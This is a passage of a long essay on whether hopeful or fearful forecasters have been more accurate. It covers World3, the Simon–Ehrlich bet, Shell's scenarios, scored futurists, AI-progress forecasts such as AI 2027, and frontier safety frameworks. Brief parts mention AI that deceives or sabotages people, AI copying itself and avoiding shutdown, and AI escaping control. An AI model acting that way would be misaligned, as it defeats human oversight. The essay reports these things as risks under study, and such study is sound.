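Later researchers who compared World3 with what happened disagree about which of its scenarios fits best. Nebel and colleagues report that Graham Turner compared the model with 30 years of data in 2008 and 40 years in 2012, and both times found that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that the double-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios were closest. Turner used the 1972 version of the model, while Herrington used a 2005 version and slightly different measures, which may explain why their results differ. The disagreement matters because one of Herrington's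 two scenarios ends in collapse from pollution, while the other mostly avoids collapse.

Nebel and colleagues let a computer adjust 35 of the model's settings to fit the data better. This reduced the overall error by 18% from the standard run. The new version still collapsed, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. But the fit got worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the basic equations stayed the same. The peak in the standard run comes at about the present, so the data come almost entirely from the period of growth. A good fit to that period can't establish that a collapse will follow, as von Foerster's curve shows.

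### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. According to Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and worked out how much of each $200 would buy. Simon would pay the difference if this $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

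The world's population grew by 800 million during the decade, but the price of the basket fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Tin and tungsten fell in price by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chrome only slightly, according to Our World in Data. Prices fell partly for the kind of reason Simon had expected. People found substitutes, such as plastic instead of aluminium for packaging (NPR, 2014).

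Simon's victory became a standard story about the folly of pessimists, but he had been lucky with the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 50 of the 84 possible 25-year bets. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side.

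This does not make Ehrlich right either. The 99 periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence, and the data end with a large rise in commodity prices. Kiel and colleagues also mention an earlier count in which Simon would have won five of ten decades, and a single bet on the whole century. Metal prices depend on recessions, cartels and wars as well as scarcity, so one decade of prices could not settle an argument about human progress. Although Ehrlich had agreed to the bet, he said it meant nothing because he was more worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb damage, which metal prices do not measure.

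In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon new bets on 15 trends, such as the amount of farmland per person and deaths from AIDS, but Simon refused. Desroches, Geloso and Szurmak later checked who would have won, as the economist Bryan Caplan describes in *Truth Serum*. By 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data, the count was nine to three. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider expected and then fell sharply.

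Simon had wanted to bet on human welfare instead, and he would have won nearly all of those bets. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and people had more food, although skin cancer became slightly more common. People's lives improved while many of the environmental trends got worse. Neither man's general outlook would have led him to forecast both, but the replication by Lu and colleagues found that expecting good things and expecting bad things are separate tendencies.

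Caplan points out how moderate Ehrlich became when money was involved. The 15 proposals contain none of the drama of *The Population Bomb*, and several describe trends an optimist would also expect, such as people using less firewood as they grow richer. Ehrlich had to choose claims that someone could check by a certain date, but he had not become more hopeful. But the historian Paul Sabin told NPR that the bet may have encouraged people to argue from the extremes in the public debate, with one side certain of catastrophe and the other certain that everything will be fine.

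### Shell's three miracles

Shell's planners differed from both Ehrlich and Simon by examining what a forecast assumed instead of asking managers to accept a gloomy or cheerful one. In the early 1970s, most oil companies expected demand to keep growing and oil to stay cheap. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell had already written one set of scenarios, which managers found interesting but didn't use. In 1972 the planners asked what would have to be true for the company's comfortable forecast to hold.

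The planners concluded that oil prices would stay steady only if three very unlikely conditions were all met. Companies would have to find enormous new oil fields, exporting countries would have to keep pumping as much as consumers wanted even when they had no use for the money, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there was almost no spare capacity. The planners also described futures in which exporters limited production and prices rose steeply.

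In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Arab producers cut their exports, and by January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had not predicted the war, and had expected the crisis a year or two later. But the company's managers had already thought about expensive oil, and Wack later wrote that Shell slowed its investment in refineries sooner than its competitors did.

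Wack's method suits AI strategy because it begins with the organisation's own hopeful plan and doesn't require planners to feel either optimistic or fearful. An AI company could list what would have to go right for its safety plan to work, such as warning signs appearing early and rivals agreeing to wait, and then ask how many of these would be miracles. However, most accounts of how much the scenarios helped Shell come from the scenario writers or their colleagues, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

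### Two hopeful stories

Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, and Peter Leyden published *The Long Boom*, a famous optimistic forecast of the internet age, in *Wired* in July 1997. It tells the history of the world up to 2020 as if it had already happened. In its scenario, new technology and open markets bring 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment, and growth could eventually double the world economy every 12 years.

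*The Limits to Growth* gives a way to check that figure. Dividing 70 by the doubling time in years gives the approximate annual growth rate in percent, so doubling every 12 years requires growth of nearly 6% a year. Actual growth from 1997 to 2019 was between 3% and 4% a year, depending on how one compares currencies, which means doubling in about 20 years. Still, the number of very poor people fell greatly, and the internet changed daily life about as much as Schwartz and Leyden expected.

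The article also has a list of ten things that could spoil the boom:

1. A new cold war between the United States and China
2. New technologies that fail to raise productivity
3. A Russia run by criminals, or one whose nationalism threatens Europe
4. A breakdown of European integration
5. Climate change that disrupts the food supply
6. A rise in crime and terrorism that makes the world pull back in fear
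7. Pollution that greatly increases cancer
8. Soaring energy prices after upheaval in the Middle East
9. An uncontrollable plague that kills 200 million people or more
10. A social and cultural backlash against progress

Parts of this list look prescient. The attacks of September 2001, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the tension between the United States and China and the Covid-19 pandemic all resemble items on it, although Covid killed far fewer than 200 million people. The main omission is the 2008 financial crisis. The article was very hopeful, but it still included many of the important dangers because its authors had deliberately looked for them.

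But Schwartz and Leyden did not give any of the dangers a probability or work out their combined effect. If each had a 10% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Their story would then be less likely than not, even though each danger was unlikely. Real dangers are often linked, which would change the figure, but readers can easily miss the combined risk when the dangers are listed next to a confident story.

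The Mont Fleur scenarios gave the dangers as much attention as the hope. In 1991 and 1992, while South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met at a conference centre near Cape Town. Adam Kahane, also from Shell, led the discussions. The group agreed on four stories about the following ten years:

- **Ostrich:** the white government hides from reality and avoids a real settlement.
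- **Lame Duck:** a settlement produces a long, weak transition in which nobody can act decisively.
- **Icarus:** a popular new government spends far more than it can afford, and the economy crashes.
- **Flight of the Flamingos:** the country makes slow, steady progress, with everyone rising together.

The stories differ in whether the parties reach a settlement, whether the transition is quick and decisive, and whether the new government's policies are affordable. A reader who dislikes an outcome can therefore see which decision leads to it. The hopeful story also includes the difficult years of transition, which many positive visions of AGI leave out.

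South Africa held its first democratic election in 1994, and the new government was more careful with money than many had feared. Some participants later held senior economic posts, including Trevor Manuel as finance minister. Admirers of the project think the Icarus story made the new leaders more cautious, but foreign lenders and investors were also pressing for caution. The participants mostly worked in politics and economics and wrote about those subjects. None of the four stories centered on AIDS, which reduced life expectancy in South Africa by about ten years.

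### Dator's four futures

James Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, tried to reduce such gaps by asking groups to consider the same four types of future every time. He had collected many images of the future from sources such as government plans, company reports and films, and decided that nearly all of them belonged to these four types.

| Type | What happens | An AI example |
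|---|---|---|
| Growth | Present trends continue | Companies sell better AI systems every year and the economy expands |
| Collapse | Important systems break down | An AI-assisted attack destroys power and payment networks |
| Discipline | People accept limits to protect something they value | Governments cap the computing power used to train AI |
| Transformation | Technology or a change in values alters the basis of human life | AI systems do nearly all the work and most of the governing |

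Dator treated growth and collapse as futures that each have winners and losers, rather than as the good future and the bad one. People who dislike their present society, for example, may welcome its collapse. A group that follows the rule can't describe only growth or only collapse, whether its members are optimistic or pessimistic.

The rule also exposes gaps in the famous works. *The Long Boom* describes growth and transformation, but mentions collapse only in its list of spoilers and hardly covers discipline. *The Limits to Growth* covers growth, collapse and discipline, but not a transformation that would make its five variables less important. However, covering all four futures does not guarantee good scenarios. The Mont Fleur group could have done so without mentioning AIDS, and Dator's method does not assign probabilities to the futures.

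### Scoring futurists without choosing the winners

These cases are all famous, so they are a biased sample. DeGeurin wrote about von Foerster's forecast because it named a Friday the 13th as doomsday, and few people look back at a dull forecast that turned out roughly right. Business schools teach Shell's scenarios because they appeared just before a crisis. Suppose 100 companies write scenarios and ten happen to include the next shock in theirs. Those ten will seem wise, and someone who studies only them will learn very little about the method.

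A few researchers have tried to avoid this problem by choosing the forecasters before looking at their results. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the research company Arb to score the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so Arb scored only predictions from their non-fiction. It searched 475 files, about a third of what they had written, and rated hundreds of predictions for accuracy and difficulty. Among predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

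Karnofsky considers this a fair record for people who were mostly guessing, and thinks Asimov's correct predictions were much less obvious than Heinlein's. Difficulty matters because anyone can score well with easy predictions, and one of Heinlein's successes was predicting that nobody would invent time travel. The writers gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be calculated. For the same reason, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used Arb's ratings rather than Brier scores when having an AI model rescore one of Asimov's articles. The model's ratings matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

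The software engineer Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one whose predictions could be scored had a poor record. Luu counted 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as correct, while Kurzweil's supporters claim 86% for the same list of predictions. Because scorers can disagree this much, it makes little sense to compare futurists scored by different people.

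Luu's comparison of methods is more useful than the percentages. The forecasters who did badly applied one big idea to every subject, and it made little difference whether they expected environmental doom or growth that would soon make everyone extremely rich. They also rarely studied their own mistakes. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. The true worldwide rate was about 0.3 years. As the date approached, Kurzweil moved the prediction later without changing his method.

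The forecasters who did better knew their subjects in depth and had learned from earlier errors. But Luu chose them from memory and acknowledges that this allows the bias the Wikipedia list was meant to prevent. They also mostly made predictions about their own industries, where forecasting may be easier. Luu's finding about bad forecasters is therefore stronger than the finding about good ones.

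### What the better work has in common

The table compares the main works on tone and on three other features that might explain their quality.

| Work | Tone | Says what the outcome depends on? | Several different futures? | Probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000* (list of innovations) | Hopeful | No | No | Roughly |
| *The Population Bomb* | Fearful | Hardly | Three, all with mass famine | No |
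| *The Limits to Growth* | Fearful | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shell, 1972 | Worried | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mont Fleur | Mixed | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The Long Boom* | Hopeful | Partly | One, with a list of threats | No |

Tone is a poor guide to the quality of these works. Kahn and Wiener were hopeful and Ehrlich was frightened, but all three were far too confident. Ehrlich and the MIT team feared similar things, but the MIT team's work has been much more useful to later researchers because the team stated what would have to happen for its forecast to come true. These researchers can change one assumption, rerun the model and see whether the result holds.

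However, attaching conditions to a forecast can make it impossible to prove wrong. The condition "if present trends continue unchanged" is never quite met, so supporters of *The Limits to Growth* can always explain away a missed forecast. A planner can reduce this problem by stating the conditions in advance, along with how to tell whether they have been met.

Ehrlich's three scenarios were variations on one future, since even the most optimistic had hundreds of millions of people starving. The opposite danger is having so many scenarios that one is bound to fit. With twelve to choose from, it is not very impressive that Turner and Herrington each found a good match.

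The history can't show whether stating probabilities improves forecasts, because only Kahn and Wiener came close to stating any. Their forecasts were specific enough for Muehlhauser to measure their overconfidence, which made them look worse than vaguer writers. Being able to measure overconfidence helps anyone who has to rely on a forecast, but it may discourage forecasters.

Six famous works are too few for firm conclusions, and it is easy to pick out the features of good work once you know which works turned out well. A better study would take every long-range report that a few institutes published in a given period, including the forgotten ones. One group of judges would rate the reports' tone and methods without knowing the outcomes, and another would score the forecasts without seeing the tone. Until someone does this, the case for stating conditions and considering varied futures rests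 mainly on how these practices help people find and correct mistakes. People planning AI strategy can get that benefit whether they start out hopeful or fearful.

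## Have hopeful or worried AI forecasters been more accurate?

People who call an AI forecast optimistic can mean that it predicts fast progress or that it predicts good results. A person can believe either without the other. The heads of AI companies tend to promise both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts equally fast progress but says it could end very badly. Some sceptics expect slow progress and little danger, while other critics expect AI to stay unreliable and do harm anyway.

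Someone who predicts that AI will do most office work by 2030 may be thrilled or terrified by the prospect. Forecasts about the speed of AI progress can often be checked within a year or two, but many of the important forecasts about its results can't be checked for decades.

### Almost everyone expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks readers would have done pretty well by expecting whatever leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

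| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
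| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. But AI did not exceed forecasts on every measure. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

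These results are less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, which raised both test scores and revenue. Anyone who predicted the faster trend was right on nearly every question, so the table is closer to evidence of one good forecast than of five.

Todd attributes the misses to two technical mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between it and the older, slower one. Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. They usually follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then forecast more accurately, without needing to become more hopeful or more worried.

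### Experts who expected progress in two fields

An earlier test produced a similar ranking on AI, but also a reason to be careful in interpreting that ranking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

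| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts had an average logarithmic score of about 1.55, compared with about 2.60 for the superforecasters' (lower is better). The outcomes surprised both groups, but surprised the superforecasters much more.

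Across all resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

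The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Either a general faith in technology or close knowledge of a field they hoped or feared would succeed would explain both results. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

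The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger survey, which Todd joined in August 2025. It puts monthly questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months both the experts and the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, which is at least the direction the errors suggest.

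### What a worried group got right

None of these comparisons groups people by how worried they are. The closest is a survey in which most participants were worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

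| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
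| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These volunteers were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, while Todd, forecasting later the same year, expected a lower score for a date a full year after theirs. The volunteers erred in both directions on other measures, forecasting too high on software repair and much too low on hacking and revenue.

Their errors about danger are the most relevant to framing. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did raise it. Many thought AI would give non-experts little useful help. If fear had inflated their estimates of bad events, as research on fear and risk suggests it would, their forecasts here and on the hacking test should have been too high, not too low. But a single 30% forecast is weak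 evidence, and some forecasters lowered both estimates because they thought companies would avoid reporting alarming results.

They did overestimate how many Americans would share their concern. Some who gave the highest figures expected job losses and safety fears to make AI one of the public's top worries. This could be a typical error of worried people, who may assume that others will soon feel as they do, but Epoch AI attributes it to technologists' familiar habit of overrating their technology.

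Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On software repair, 87% of the ranges contained it, so they could have been narrower. On revenue, only 58% did. Participants had much less data on the real-world effects of AI than on test scores, which may explain why they were overconfident only about revenue.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast

Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, is among the best-known worried forecasters. He and his colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, with accuracy as the stated goal. In it, companies automate their own AI research during 2027 and quickly reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The team first wrote a grim ending in which companies race ahead, then a more hopeful one, from roughly the same premises, in which developers slow down. Readers can therefore score the early part of the scenario for accuracy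 without deciding which ending is more likely.

Many readers took the title as a firm date. The team later explained that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be far from the median. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They were grading their own predictions, and their estimate depended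 on grouping the predictions by type before averaging. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%.

By August 2026, more data had raised the estimate to 70–90%, according to the same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the scenario, the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects by then, which apparently had not happened. The team's largest error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the volunteers in the 2025 survey also had. But they underestimated revenue. Todd notes that they projected the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

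Then the main error became underestimating the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the work. If this is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The team had updated their mathematical model less than three months earlier, and even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave this outcome less than a 4% chance. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

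They fear this development most, yet they had thought it very unlikely to come so soon, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear was driving their numbers. They have also moved their dates both earlier and later, whereas we might expect frightened forecasters to move them only earlier. In the August update they conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased when choosing the model's inputs. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, a precaution any team can take, whether its members are hopeful or worried.

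### Why outcomes are harder to score

All these results concern speed. There is much less evidence for judging forecasts of whether AI will turn out well, because the gravest ones are about events decades away. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to the Longterm Wiki.

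A few safe years barely help to show whether the experts or the superforecasters are more accurate. If each group's estimated risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first ten years is about 99.6% on the experts' estimate and 99.95% on the superforecasters'. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would, after ten safe years, lower the experts' chance of being right from 50% to 49.9%. If the risk is instead concentrated after AI becomes much more powerful, safe years before then would be even weaker evidence.

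Human extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecasts. Many of the warnings are conditional as well. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow AI development, and their forecast dates assume no slowdown. If companies paused and no disaster followed, that would not show who had been right.

One way to avoid the wait is to ask forecasters what their fellow panellists will think later, as the expert panel did with a question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. A prediction about colleagues' opinions isn't a probability that something will happen, so the results need careful reporting. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of that question after readers objected, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

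Another approach is to trust the long-term views of whoever forecasts best in the short term. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its tournament and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various existential risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This is a direct answer to the title question and the best one available, but the test is weak because participants differed little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

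### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger, to test whether they disagreed only because they hadn't listened to each other. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

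The groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but hardly changed their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited a development outside the project, that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

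The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including much lower human well-being or population, were closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement about whether AI will be a catastrophe is therefore about timing.

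The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group would be reassured if no such finding came, because years of progress would have passed without the abilities they feared. The sceptics wanted demonstrations more than theory, so they would become more worried if the abilities were found. But on average the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

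The remaining disagreement was mostly about starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust a chain of reasoning. Both starting points are choices about which past cases to compare AI with, and people can make either choice calmly.

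Several sceptics did not consider themselves relaxed about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Does worry come before the forecast or after it?

Worried people have often forecast fast AI progress, and forecasts of fast progress have often been right. Mood could explain the connection, but none of these projects measured it, and there are at least three other explanations.

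- **Knowledge:** people who follow AI closely may see both how fast it is improving and what could go wrong.
- **The forecast itself:** someone who concludes that superhuman AI is two years away has good reason to worry that safety research won't be ready.
- **Recruitment:** a newsletter about AI risk attracts worried readers, and the institute found its concerned participants through a funder of AI safety work and the community around it.

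AI company leaders speak hopefully about AI, while Kokotajlo and colleagues are alarmed by it. Both groups predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, though their forecasts were at first slightly too fast. Despite their different moods, both groups have inside knowledge of AI companies. But the leaders also gain from promising investors fast progress, so their public statements may not match what they privately expect.

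The adversarial project can't separate worry from expertise, because all 11 concerned participants were experts and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Its organisers noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests conscientiousness. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to new experience, but neither group took a personality test.

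Some of the missing evidence may already exist, because the organisers of the 2025 survey asked people both how likely a terrible outcome was and what they expected to happen that year. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and found no reliable difference in accuracy on the AI research tests (p = 0.39). It did not report the same comparison between more and less worried people. Most of the questions had about 350 answers, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one induced fear has on risk judgements. But everyone was forecasting the same few events in one unusual year, so if one group was more accurate, its members may all have benefited from the same luck.

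Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether changes in worry tend to come before or after changes in forecasts. The expert panel already surveys its members monthly, so it could add questions about how worried they are and what they have read about AI since the last survey. Researchers could also use a short test of facts about AI to compare equally knowledgeable people with different levels of worry.

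Even that would not rule out an unmeasured cause, so the strongest evidence would come from randomly assigning several hundred forecasters to hopeful or fearful frames, as in the experiment with the two teams. The questions should all resolve within a year and cover harms (such as cyberattacks), benefits (such as successful drug trials) and neutral measures (such as test scores). If a fearful frame works through fear, it should raise estimates of harm more than the other estimates, whereas greater knowledge should make all three kinds more accurate.

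## How do AI companies and governments frame their plans, and what should they change?

AI companies and governments can't wait for an experiment like that, because they are already deciding what to build, fund and forbid. Companies' published safety rules focus mostly on dangers, while their leaders express hope in separate essays. Governments have changed their emphasis several times since 2023.

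### Safety rules built from lists of dangers

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities would make an AI model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then need. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

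The table shows which dangers have thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological ones | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Yes | No |
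| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that deceives or sabotages people | Yes | Yes | No, but under study |

All three companies framed their plans around danger, but they listed different dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now relies on other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its tools (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). So a fearful frame doesn't guarantee that planners will cover the dangers well. Comparing their list with a rival's is an easy way to find gaps.

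None of the companies has a matching list of benefits it could lose by being too cautious. They do consider benefits. Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and Google DeepMind writes of "balancing safety with innovation". But the people deciding have a detailed account of the harms and only a general idea of the benefits. This could make them too cautious, but it could also make them too lax, because vague benefits are easy to exaggerate.

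A threshold matters only if somebody has to act when a model crosses it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies. All 12 cover accountability and nine cover how often to test models, but only eight describe conditions for halting development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that at the time of the April 2025 rewrite, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at "Critical", the framework's highest level. Sixteen months later, one of its models seemed to have reached that level, and OpenAI worked out much of its response while developing the model.

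The frameworks don't set safety budgets. The closest public figure is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Anthropic publishes safety goals and reports on whether it has met them. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had started two ambitious security research projects. But it describes these goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

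### Hope in the essays

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written at length about both his hopes and his fears for AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggested that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described dangers including AI that escapes control, terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment, and proposed defences. Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is more consistently hopeful. Altman wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had begun. He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and they did.

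Neither man set a threshold, a budget or a duty in these essays. At AI companies, the documents that restrict what staff may do start from danger, while the hopeful ones mostly explain why the work is worth doing. But fear has less control over the companies than those restrictions suggest. Their largest decisions are about data centres and training, and they make those partly because they are hopeful that demand for AI will be enormous.

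Companies also use the optimistic and fearful frames side by side. Anthropic (2026) introduces its safety policy with the good that AI could do for science, health care and education. OpenAI (2026) starts its public policy agenda with its mission to benefit all of humanity, then puts safety first among its priorities. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins its list of important facts with the model's hacking ability, while the company greeted the public that day with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026).

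There is nothing wrong with writing differently for different readers, provided that the people deciding on the release don't rely on the slogan.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, along with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

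GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That can be true even if, as the blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that automate or greatly speed up AI research. If it is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its rivals can already make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Outside these two situations, it says only that it would strongly consider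 pausing.

Google DeepMind also takes rivals into account, and may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. Suppose five companies release similar models that together create a 10% chance of a disaster. If any one company held back, the chance would be 9.5%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only half a percentage point. Those claims account for 2.5 points in total, and no company takes responsibility for the other 7.5.

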